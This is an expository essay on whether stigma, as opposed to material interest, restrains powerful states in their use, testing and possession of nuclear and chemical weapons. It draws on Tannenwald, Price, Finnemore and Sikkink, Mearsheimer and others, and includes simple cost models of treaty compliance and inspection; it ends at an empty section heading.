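# Does Stigma Change What Powerful States Do with Dangerous Technologies?

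## What stigma is and how its effect can be told from interest

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and armed forces had detailed plans for using them. Similarly, armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War but largely avoided it in the Second. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald cites military historians who observe that this is unusual, because a weapon that proves useful once rarely goes unused the next time.

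Governments may have left these weapons unused because of stigma, or because the weapons were dangerous, clumsy or unnecessary. Both explanations predict non-use, so non-use alone cannot show which is right. Some scholars credit stigma, some credit self-interest, and others think stigma works only under certain conditions. The disagreement matters in practice because campaigners who want to ban a weapon usually hope that stigma will move even the powerful states that refuse to sign the ban. That hope now extends to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and to advanced AI.

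### Norm, taboo, stigma and shaming

A norm is a shared expectation about what states should or should not do. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules, and that observers recognise a broken norm by the disapproval that follows. A habit that a state could drop without condemnation is not a norm in this sense.

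A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, whatever the advantage. Tannenwald's 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo* associates the word with absoluteness, unthinking acceptance and an expectation that something awful will follow a violation. Few prohibitions on weapons fully fit that description. Tannenwald concedes that the norm against nuclear use did not fit it in the early years, though some officials were already calling it a taboo.

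Both words refer to a belief about conduct, and that belief is easily confused with the conduct itself. A historian who infers a taboo from the fact that nobody dropped a bomb, and then uses the taboo to explain that fact, is arguing in a circle. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore insist that researchers measure a norm separately from the behaviour they want it to explain.

Stigma is a mark of disgrace attached to a weapon, a practice or the state that engages in it. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, takes the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman and describes four steps in imposing it: people label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and give the labelled party a lower status and worse treatment. Labelling alone is not enough for full stigma. Adler-Nissen's example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks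 countries by how corrupt they seem and affects how much development aid they get.

Labelling a weapon often means sorting it into a category. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes the first step in stigmatising an object as separating it from things that otherwise resemble it. A United Nations commission did this in August 1948, when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. The physics of the weapons did not require this division, and during the 1950s the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, still thought small nuclear weapons would inevitably come to count as conventional.

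Shaming is public condemnation of a state by governments or campaigners, meant to change its conduct. It may not produce stigma, because the condemned government can reject the charge or, as Adler-Nissen points out, take pride in it. A count of hostile UN resolutions therefore measures shaming and is only weak evidence of stigma.

### Three routes from disgrace to restraint

If a weapon carries stigma, there are at least three ways the stigma could keep a government from using it. We can call them belief, standing and punishment.

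On the belief route, leaders come to think that the act is wrong. They reason that "we just don't do things like this", without weighing the consequences. Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), calls this legitimacy, meaning that an actor follows a rule because it believes the rule ought to be obeyed. President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings, halted them the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

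On the standing route, leaders may privately see nothing wrong with a weapon and still care what other governments think of a state that uses it. Finnemore and Sikkink name three such motives for states that adopt a norm after others have, none of which requires a threat: pressure to conform, a wish for international legitimacy, and the leaders' own self-esteem. In *Socializing States*, a book on how human rights law influences governments, Goodman and Jinks call this process "acculturation" and distinguish it from both persuasion and material inducement.

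Stigma works through punishment when leaders neither share the disapproval nor mind it, but expect others to act on it. A foreign parliament may impose sanctions, an ally may close its bases to the state's forces, or voters at home may remove the government.

Stigma and interest are hard to separate when a leader holds back for fear of the consequences. A leader who fears sanctions is making the same sort of calculation as one who fears a counter-attack. In Hurd's scheme, both act out of prudence, since neither obeys the rule because it seems right. Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, can fairly say that conscience played no part. Yet *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), a review of theories about why nuclear weapons have gone unused, classes a leader's fear that the public will reject nuclear use as immoral as a normative restraint, alongside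 a leader's own sense that such use is unthinkable. Scholars who agree on every fact about a decision can therefore disagree about whether it shows stigma or interest. Tannenwald calls public opinion ambiguous in this respect, because politicians consider it out of self-interest but it also brings moral views into policy.

From here on, a loss counts as a social cost if it would disappear in a world where nobody regarded the act as disgraceful, and as a material cost if it would remain. When an ally closes its bases, the cost is social if it does so because its voters are horrified and material if it does so because it fears becoming a target. Retaliation is material, and so is the fear of setting a precedent, which Goddard and Larkin list among the rationalist explanations. A government may leave its nuclear weapons alone so that others are less likely to use theirs in a future crisis, and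 it could reason that way without any moral feeling.

Sanctions hurt a treasury whatever the motive behind them, so a realist may object that this attributes too much to stigma. But the question is whether the state would have acted differently if others had attached no disgrace to the act, so the reason for a loss matters more than its form. Insincere condemnation is harder to deal with. In the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while it was building its own, and US officials regarded the proposals largely as propaganda. Penalties that a rival would have imposed on any pretext belong with the material costs, even when the rival expresses outrage in announcing them. It is often unclear how much of a penalty the rival would have imposed anyway.

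### Five things a state might change

A claim that stigma changed what a state did is incomplete unless it specifies whether the change was in the state's words or in its use, testing, possession or research of the weapon. A state can change any of these without changing the others.

An intense stigma on using nuclear weapons has coexisted with broad permission for some states to possess them. Tannenwald defines "use" as dropping or launching a weapon in any circumstances other than a test, which excludes threats, deterrence and alliance commitments. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons for decades, while they built tens of thousands of warheads. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets five states keep theirs until complete disarmament.

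A change in what a state says is weak evidence of any other change, because words are usually the easiest thing to change. Both superpowers felt obliged to join disarmament talks for the sake of moral legitimacy, "however cynically", in Tannenwald's words, and both went on arming. Tannenwald thinks the talks still helped to spread the antinuclear argument, so words should not be dismissed entirely.

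Giving up testing or possession is a larger sacrifice. A state that stops testing keeps its weapons but loses some of its ability to improve them. A state that destroys its stock can no longer use the weapon immediately, though it may be able to rebuild if its researchers stay at work. Research is probably the hardest of the five for outsiders to check, and people cannot easily condemn work they cannot see, so it is a poor place to look for the effects of foreign disapproval.

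### A test for decisive stigma

A little arithmetic makes the question sharper. Let B be the benefit that a state's leaders expect from an act, M the material cost and S the social cost, all in the same units. Without stigma, the state acts if B is greater than M. With stigma, it acts only if B is greater than M + S. Stigma is decisive, meaning that the state would have acted otherwise without it, only when

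M < B < M + S.

The three cases below are illustrations with invented numbers.

| Illustration | B | M | S | Without stigma | With stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint anyway | 10 | 12 | 5 | refrains (10 < 12) | refrains (10 < 17) |
| Stigma decides | 10 | 7 | 5 | acts (10 > 7) | refrains (10 < 12) |
| Stigma overridden | 30 | 7 | 5 | acts (30 > 7) | acts (30 > 12) |

The stigma is equally strong in all three cases but changes the outcome in only one. With M at 7 and S at 5, stigma changes the decision only when the benefit of an act falls between 7 and 12. A real stigma could therefore go decades without changing a decision if no crisis produced a benefit in that range.

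Stigma can be decisive without being the only cause. Where it decides, the material cost is also necessary: without M, a benefit of 10 outweighs a social cost of 5. Tannenwald defends roughly this position. She claims that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation of the overall pattern of nuclear non-use, and she expressly does not claim that it is the only cause or that it explains most of the pattern. To refute her, a critic needs to show that generals' military reasons for holding back were enough by themselves, not just that they had such reasons.

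Sometimes each cause is enough by itself to produce restraint, and the restraint is then overdetermined. The first row of the table doesn't quite qualify, because a social cost of 5 could not stop an act worth 10. If S were 15, either cost alone would hold the state back, and removing one of them would change nothing. Overdetermined restraint is awkward to argue about because each side can correctly point to a sufficient cause.

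A violation does not prove that the stigma was absent. In the case where the state acts despite the stigma, its net gain falls from 23 to 18, and it has reason to reduce that loss by hiding the act or making excuses for it.

One of the test's two weaknesses is that it treats the three quantities as independent. Tannenwald warns that seemingly practical factors, such as whether an army is ready to use a weapon, may themselves be products of an earlier taboo. If stigma leads a government to spend twenty years developing alternatives, the benefit of using the old weapon might drop from 10 to 6 while M stays at 7. A historian who applies the test at the end of that period will conclude that the government would have held back even without stigma, and will miss that stigma lowered the benefit. A low benefit can also lead to stigma, if powerful states encourage a stigma on weapons they never needed.

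The test's other weakness is that it handles belief poorly. The social cost, S, includes lost self-respect, so it makes room for a leader's conscience. But Hurd argues that someone who has truly absorbed a rule comes to see their own interests differently and no longer feels a conflict between interest and obligation. Such a leader may never do the subtraction. The test works best for the standing and punishment routes, where leaders do weigh one thing against another.

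### What could count as evidence

Nobody can measure B, M and S directly. Records of how often states obey a rule don't help, because fear, self-interest and conviction all produce obedience. Hurd asks what anyone could conclude from learning that states follow some rule 20, 70 or 98 per cent of the time. He also objects to the common practice of assuming self-interest until someone proves otherwise, because self-interest is also a claim about motives and needs the same kind of proof.

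Records of private deliberations are the most direct evidence of whether stigma or interest drove a decision. If material interest explains everything, minutes and memoranda should discuss escalation, targets, stockpiles and alternatives, but not disgrace. If stigma had an effect, Tannenwald expects to find "taboo talk", in which officials cite public revulsion as a drawback or say that the act would simply be wrong. She also looks at who bears the burden of proof. In 1945 it lay on the few who doubted that the United States should use the bomb, and in her account it later moved to anyone who proposed using the bomb.

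The weakness of these records is that officials tailor what they say to their colleagues and to posterity. Someone who opposes a strike on military grounds may bring up world opinion just to win the argument. Memoirs are worse because, as Hurd notes, leaders like to appear afterwards as either good international citizens or hard-headed operators. Silence is the most ambiguous evidence, since officials might never raise an option either because the taboo against it is at full strength or because nobody thinks the weapon is useful.

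A second approach is to look for weapons that would have been useful and went unused. If M was low and B was clearly positive, S is the main remaining explanation. Tannenwald chooses wars in which the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She opens her book with the 1991 Gulf War, when, she argues, a small nuclear weapon used on Iraqi troops in the desert would not have killed many civilians. Much depends on whose estimate of usefulness one accepts. Scholars may later see a benefit that commanders did not, or overlook a drawback that commanders took seriously, such as drawing down a small stockpile or setting a precedent. It is also hard to explain why something did not happen. The decades without nuclear use were also decades without conventional war between the major powers, and the causes of the two are hard to separate.

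Concessions of something a government values are more promising evidence of stigma, because they are at least observable. If, after a campaign of condemnation, a government scrapped a weapon that its military wanted to keep, stigma is a plausible cause. But governments have every reason to describe the disposal of useless stock as a sacrifice, so researchers have to return to the private record to check whether the people making the concession thought at the time that they were giving up something valuable. The state may also have disarmed in exchange for aid or a security guarantee. These are material benefits, and a state that accepts them may have felt no disgrace.

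Leaders who have run secret weapons programmes seem to have expected a loss if others found out. States that break a norm openly and then explain themselves at length also seem to expect a loss. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the United States would have had no need to justify its landmines in South Korea if it had not recognised a norm against them, but it still kept the mines there. Secrecy and excuses suggest that S is above zero, but they are also what one would expect where other interests outweigh stigma. Secrecy also has ordinary military uses, such as surprise and keeping an enemy from preparing defences.

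Concealment does help to tell the routes apart. Hurd expects a rule that rests on coercion to fail when the enforcer isn't looking. A government that breaks a norm only in secret is probably worried about its standing or about punishment. A government that holds back even when nobody would know has given some evidence that it believes in the norm.

A final test is whether restraint lasts when the stakes rise. In Hurd's account, compliance that rests on self-interest should change quickly when the payoffs change, while compliance that rests on conviction should last longer. Continued restraint as a war turns against a state is therefore good evidence for stigma, but it isn't conclusive. A desperate war can raise the danger of escalation along with the value of the weapon, so that M rises with B and the state holds back for material reasons. If a state gives way when the benefit reaches 30,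 the stigma was worth less than the difference between 30 and the material cost, but it may still have restrained the state when the benefit was 10.

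## The case that stigma restrains powerful states

Most people explain the non-use of nuclear weapons by deterrence. A government deters an enemy by threatening costs the enemy would find unacceptable, and leaders who expect nuclear retaliation have a reason not to strike first. The scholars who credit stigma mostly accept this explanation but consider it incomplete. They are constructivists, meaning they think a state's interests depend partly on shared ideas about how a respectable state behaves, and not only on power and wealth. In their view, deterrence explains too few of the cases, and it takes for granted what most needs explaining, which is why leaders find some costs unacceptable and others tolerable.

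### What deterrence leaves unexplained

Tannenwald starts from four patterns, the most important being that nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons in wars where nobody could retaliate in kind. The United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming advantage for roughly the first ten years of the nuclear era. It later fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq without using a nuclear weapon, although in Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Britain did not use its nuclear weapons in the Falklands in 1982, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, even though it lost that war.

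States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina attacked Britain, and in 1991 Iraq fired on Israel and on American troops, even though Israel and the United States together had some 20,000 warheads. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers may have counted on the general revulsion against nuclear use. Most states that never acquired the bomb don't live in daily fear of nuclear attack, although they are defenceless against it. And some, such as Sweden and Switzerland, could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, even though the United States had not promised to protect them.

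Some of these patterns are stronger evidence than others. Argentina's generals might have reasoned that Britain would not use a nuclear weapon over a few islands because the islands weren't worth it, which is a judgement about benefit rather than disgrace. The wars in which retaliation was impossible are stronger evidence because they remove the largest material reason for restraint. Other material reasons remain, such as a shortage of bombs or fear of the long-term consequences, and Tannenwald treats these as a separate rival explanation.

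Another possible explanation is that people turned against major war in general, and nuclear weapons went unused because no major war came. Tannenwald discusses James Lee Ray and John Mueller, who argue along these lines. Mueller even calls the weapons irrelevant. But an aversion to major war cannot explain why nuclear powers did not use these weapons in the many smaller wars they fought after 1945.

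Tannenwald's claim is narrower than her critics sometimes suppose. She thinks fear of retaliation explains well why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, and she allows for luck. She calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation, but not the whole of it. In her account, norms rarely determine an outcome, but they make some courses of action more likely and others less so. A claim of that kind has to be judged on all the cases together.

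### Three effects of a taboo

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of a taboo. The regulative effect, the one that the test for decisive stigma captures, is to restrain conduct that states would otherwise engage in. Her example is the injunction against using nuclear weapons first.

The nuclear taboo's constitutive effect is to define categories and identities. The taboo helped create the category of "weapons of mass destruction", and with it the idea that all other weapons are ordinary tools of war. It also became part of what people mean by a civilised state. During the 1991 Gulf War, critics of Saddam Hussein said that "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons". A president who believes this cannot treat a nuclear strike as just another option with serious drawbacks, because ordering one would mean becoming a barbarian.

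The permissive effect is a side effect of the other two. When attention is focused on one kind of weapon, other kinds attract less criticism, and Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo may have shielded non-nuclear weapons in this way. The Syrian civil war offers a parallel with poison gas. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that a chemical attack moved foreign governments, particularly the United States, towards action after more than 100,000 casualties had failed to do so. Anyone who campaigns against a single weapon should worry that stigma could change which weapon a state uses without reducing the number of people it kills.

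### How a weapon becomes disgraceful

The history doesn't fit very well with the objection a realist might raise, that the disgrace merely follows from the destruction a weapon causes. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the firestorms in Tokyo did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima a few months later. The nuclear taboo came to cover small weapons as well as large ones, and the attempt to promote "peaceful nuclear explosions" failed despite their practical uses.

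Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, developed the best-known account of how a weapon becomes stigmatized, using the case of poison gas. In his account, much of the stigma arose by accident. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had made one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies ignored it in the First World War. Afterwards the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby wildly exaggerated what gas could do, hoping to win tariffs and preserve the armies' gas departments. Opponents of gas were making the same frightening claims, so nobody contradicted them, and the campaign backfired by prompting demands for a new ban.

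At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition on using gas first, even though a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Delegates accepted the prohibition because it seemed only to repeat earlier ones. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which for decades remained the main legal ban on using gas. Each ban was justified by citing the one before. Price and Tannenwald think that without the 1899 declaration, which hardly anyone took seriously, the later agreements would probably have failed.

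The stigma also drew on ideas about who counted as civilised. The Hague declaration bound its members only in wars against one another, and regulating warfare was one of the marks of a civilised state. Gas therefore became a weapon that civilised states did not use on each other, which made it harder to use in Europe and easier to excuse elsewhere. Italy defended its gas attacks on Ethiopia in 1935–36 by arguing that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, answered criticism of Iraqi gas attacks by saying "You are living on a civilized continent". If Price is right, this stigma protects a state's peers better than it protects outsiders, and it might restrain a powerful state strongly in one war and hardly at all in the next.

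The norm against gas built on older ones. States had already prohibited poison, and Finnemore and Sikkink report Price's view that the association between gas and poison helped to sustain the ban on gas. The norm of protecting civilians also mattered. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that the public grew used to pictures of bombed cities but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. Campaigners against landmines later used graphic images of injured bodies to similar effect. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short.

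None of this explains why the chemical taboo spread while a prohibition on napalm did not, a gap that the political scientist Daniel Drezner counts among constructivism's weaknesses in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*. Price's approach suggests that napalm was not prohibited in the same way because it had no equivalent of the 1899 declaration, but that kind of explanation is easy to give afterwards. An account based on historical accidents cannot predict which weapon will become stigmatized, even if it is correct about the effects of stigma once it exists.

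### How disapproval spreads between governments

Finnemore and Sikkink offer a more general model, in which a norm passes through three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant persuaded governments to protect wounded soldiers and helped found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and governments at this stage rarely adopt the standard without strong pressure at home.

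Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. More governments then adopt it quickly, often without domestic pressure, because others have. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Votes for women took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines moved faster. In May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 supported the treaty that December. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, as most people have with the rule that armies may not shoot medics.

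Finnemore and Sikkink link the motives behind a cascade (conformity, legitimacy and self-esteem) to domestic politics. They argue that citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so foreign disapproval can weaken a leader's position even where foreigners cannot punish anyone.

The model is less encouraging about powerful states than it looks. Some states matter more than others, and France and Britain, both landmine producers, may have helped set off the cascade when they backed the ban in mid-1997. But the cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to join. A norm can therefore spread through most of the world without the strongest state accepting it, and the number of members is a poor guide to what that state does. Finnemore and Sikkink also concede that nobody had yet explained why norms reach a tipping point or could predict when one would.

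Their model describes governments in aggregate. To explain how individual officials respond, constructivists turn to *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Johnston distinguishes persuasion, in which officials change their minds, from social influence, in which they want the group's praise and dislike its contempt. An official under social influence may go along in public while remaining unconvinced. This is the standing route from the previous section, applied to diplomats who meet the same colleagues year after year and notice who is applauded and who is isolated.

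If praise and disgrace influence what states do, as the theory holds, large groups may work better than small ones because there are more people to impress or disappoint. People who think of diplomacy as bargaining tend to prefer small groups, because a deal among five is easier to reach than a deal among fifty.

*Social States* (Johnston 2007) adds a third process, mimicking, in which a newcomer copies what the others do. The book follows Chinese diplomats from 1980 to 2000 through four security forums, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the negotiations that produced the nuclear test ban China signed. Johnston concludes that China accepted more arms control commitments that limited its own freedom because its officials had increasing contact with these institutions, and that material power interests do not account for the change. The effect of this contact is hard to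 isolate because China was opening its economy in the same decades, so its stake in good relations was growing along with its diplomats' experience.

### Where the predictions differ

Much of the evidence fits both views. The United States came to rely less on nuclear weapons later in the Cold War, and Tannenwald acknowledges that each view can explain this, since the Soviet arsenal had caught up and the stigma had grown. Telling the views apart requires cases where they imply different outcomes.

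One such situation is a choice between two weapons with similar effects. If only material interest matters, a weapon's label should make no difference when the damage, cost and risk of retaliation are the same. If stigma matters, leaders should sometimes refuse a small nuclear weapon and order a conventional raid that kills more people. The two views also predict different changes over time. On the material view, leaders should reconsider a weapon whenever the military balance makes it useful again, whereas Tannenwald expects the burden of proof on anyone proposing nuclear use to keep rising as the taboo deepens. If Johnston is right, a government should concede more before a large audience than in private talks, even when the material stakes are identical.

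The views also differ on how states behave when they break the rule. A government that cares only about military results has no reason to be embarrassed by an effective weapon, and early users of gas were not especially embarrassed. Germany argued during the First World War that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would oblige the United States to bayonet and machine-gun "the next savage race" it fought, when it could use gas to blind them for an hour and disarm them.

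By the 1980s this argument had disappeared. Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and that even then it said it supported the general prohibition and claimed self-defence. In Syria both sides denied using gas, and Price (2013) argued that the attack there was, oddly, strengthening the taboo.

That last argument deserves suspicion, because if obedience and violation both support the taboo, it is unclear what could count against it. The German case shows what could. If a state used gas openly, defended it as a legitimate weapon and met little protest, that would be strong evidence that the taboo had failed.

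### Whether moral language is cheap talk

Denials and professions of principle are easy to make, and a government can call gas abhorrent while ordering more of it. Tannenwald's first reply to this objection is that some of the American officials who spoke of a nuclear taboo in private, including President Eisenhower, resented it and wanted to destroy it. People sometimes exaggerate their scruples, but they have little reason to invent a constraint they are trying to get rid of.

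Her other reply is that having to justify their acts constrains governments even if they are insincere. A government that has to defend an act needs a reason its audience might accept, and such reasons are limited. Iraq claimed a right to protect its own territory, a defense that would be useless to a state that gassed another country's troops while invading it. Once a government has relied on a reason, it can also expect others to quote it back. Tannenwald adds that arms control treaties, nuclear-free zones and the nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have multiplied the places where a government would have to defend using one. Officials who foresee those arguments may drop a proposal before it reaches the president because nobody can write a public defense of it.

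How much this narrows a leader's choices depends on how broadly the accepted reasons can be interpreted, and self-defence can be interpreted very broadly. It also depends on whether others can prove who was responsible. A government that can deny the act doesn't need to justify it. For most of its war with Iran, Iraq used gas while denying it.

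## The case that material interest decides

Realists can accept that many people consider a weapon disgraceful and still deny that this changes what powerful states do with it. They offer a general theory of why rules between states have little effect, and specific arguments about treaties, deterrence and inspections.

### Rules that follow power

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is the best-known proponent of the general theory. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can hurt others, that none can be sure what the others intend, and that each thinks strategically about its own survival. He argues that none of these conditions alone makes a state aggressive, but that together they make states fear one another and want more military power than their rivals have.

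States still cooperate in this world, but they worry that the other side will gain more from a deal or will cheat on it. Cheating is especially dangerous in military affairs, because new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly. Mearsheimer therefore expects agreements to roughly reflect the existing distribution of power, citing the Cold War arms treaties as examples. He defines institutions as the rules that states negotiate for cooperating and competing. Many theorists think these rules rest on norms. In his view, the strongest states shape them to keep or increase their power, and they matter "only on the margins".

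The history of arms control partly supports him. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that governments have sought advantage over their rivals as well as stability and disarmament, often in the same negotiation. His main case is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, ask why major states would put resources into institutions if institutions don't matter. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. This answer is weak because he also assumes that states think strategically. He could say instead that strong states invest in rules because the rules serve them, but then the rules must have some effect, even if only on weak states.

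### Why high compliance proves little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. Some legal scholars and political scientists conclude that persuasion and consultation do more than punishment to secure compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that this inference is unsafe, because states may be complying with treaties that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who checks whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras by comparing their concerts with those in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music.

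Governments also choose which treaties to sign. Downs and his co-authors define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If states mostly sign shallow treaties, they will mostly comply, and their compliance is little evidence of what a demanding treaty would achieve.

An example with invented numbers shows why depth matters. Suppose two rivals each plan to own 1,000 missiles. A shallow treaty limits each to 990. It is worth 2 a year to each side, and a side that cheats makes a one-off gain of 1. If the other side would respond by suspending the treaty for a year, cheating would gain 1 but lose 2, so both comply. A deep treaty limits each side to 300. It is worth 10 a year to each, but a side that secretly keeps all its missiles gains 60, because it outnumbers its rival by more than three to one. To deter that, the suspension would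 have to last more than six years. Rivals who doubt that anyone would suspend a treaty for that long will sign the shallow one, which requires each to give up only ten missiles, and comply with it fully.

If breaking a treaty also carries a stigma of 5, the shallow treaty can be enforced without any punishment, but the deep one still needs a suspension of more than five and a half years. A stigma of fixed strength therefore looks most effective for the treaties that need the least enforcement.

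Downs and colleagues calculate that when two sides start from tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They find a similar pattern in arms control. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The naval treaty of the early 1920s required more, and states broke it more often. The United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

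The 1991 strategic arms treaty is harder for them to explain, since it cut warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for punishing violations. They reply that the Soviet system that would have kept arming was disappearing anyway. That may be right, but the argument depends heavily on guessing what a state would otherwise have done. A treaty can also seem to require little change because earlier condemnation had already led the government to drop the weapon from its plans.

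### Restraint without shame

Deterrence explains restraint without appealing to stigma, but Goddard and Larkin think scholars wrongly conflate two versions of it. In one, the damage that nuclear retaliation would do is enough to deter an enemy. The realist Kenneth Waltz held that anyone can see that provoking a nuclear reply is foolish, and that "complicated calculations are not required". In the other, a threat restrains an enemy only if the enemy believes it. Critics of President Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation complained that it would leave the United States to choose between surrender and suicide, so an enemy might not take it seriously.

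Neither version directly covers wars against countries without nuclear weapons, which Tannenwald treats as her best evidence. But such a country may have a nuclear-armed patron, and the fear of setting a precedent applies in these wars too. That fear should matter most to a state with strong conventional forces, because weaker enemies could offset that advantage with nuclear weapons if nuclear use became ordinary.

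A precedent needs a line that everyone recognises. The economist Thomas Schelling described one in his 2005 Nobel lecture, reproduced as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*. He points out that by the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, yet people still treated every nuclear weapon as different. Schelling calls this "simply an established convention". Conventions can hold without moral feeling. Driving on the wrong side of the road, for example, is dangerous because other drivers rely on the rule, whether or not anyone thinks it immoral. The penalty for breaking such a convention is therefore material rather than social. However, Schelling also says that small size was "no excuse from the curse", and the word "curse" suggests something more than a convention.

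### When no inspection is acceptable

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals who both held back could keep the same balance of power for less money. Yet rivals rarely limit their weapons, and the usual explanation is that they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in to show that it is not cheating. Fear of cheating does not by itself explain why rivals so seldom use inspections to save this money.

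In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can respond by going to war or by arming itself. A deal requires inspections that are likely enough to catch cheating but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these can conflict. Let everything the two states are quarrelling over be worth 100. A war would leave the inspecting state with 55 and the inspected state with 40, and would destroy 5. A deal saves that 5, which is also the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 0.05 a month, has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each month, and would improve the inspected state's position by 30 if it succeeded. A month of cheating is then worth 0.02 × 30 − 0.05, or 0.55. The cheat forfeits the reward if the programme succeeds and becomes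 known, or if inspectors find it first. If *p* is the monthly chance that they find it, the deal deters cheating when

(0.02 + 0.98*p*) × 5 ≥ 0.55,

which requires *p* to be at least about 9 per cent.

The other requirement sets an upper limit. The inspected state can shut the inspectors out and still expect about 40, so a deal can give the inspecting state at most about 60. If its inspectors learn enough to raise its prospects in a war from 55 to more than 60, it will prefer to attack, and the inspected state, expecting this, will refuse inspections. Suppose each percentage point of detection adds 0.2 to those prospects. Inspections are then safe up to 25 per cent detection, and any level between 9 and 25 per cent is acceptable. If each point adds 1, inspections are safe only up to 5 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent minimum, so no level is acceptable.

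Coe and Vaynman think Iraq was in that position before the 2003 war. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but to prove this it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded his life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing visits to these places, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

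The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the opposite case. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without exposing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after concluding that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This last change fits poorly with strict realism, because the leaders' judgement changed more than the balance of power did. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible.

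Stigma can reduce the amount of inspection a deal needs, but only between states that already trust each other's sense of shame, and such states are rarely in an arms race. In the example, if being exposed as a cheat brought a social penalty of 5, the total penalty would double and the necessary chance of detection would fall from 9 per cent to under 4. Even the state that can safely allow only 5 per cent could then make a deal. But the inspecting state would have to believe in that social penalty, and it cannot measure how much a rival's leaders would mind disgrace the way it can count missiles. Leaders who plan to cheat have every reason to say they would mind a great deal. Cheating also brings no condemnation until it is discovered. With no chance of early detection, the social penalty would have to be above 22 to deter the programme, and by the time anyone imposed it the cheat would already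 have the weapon.

### What the material view predicts

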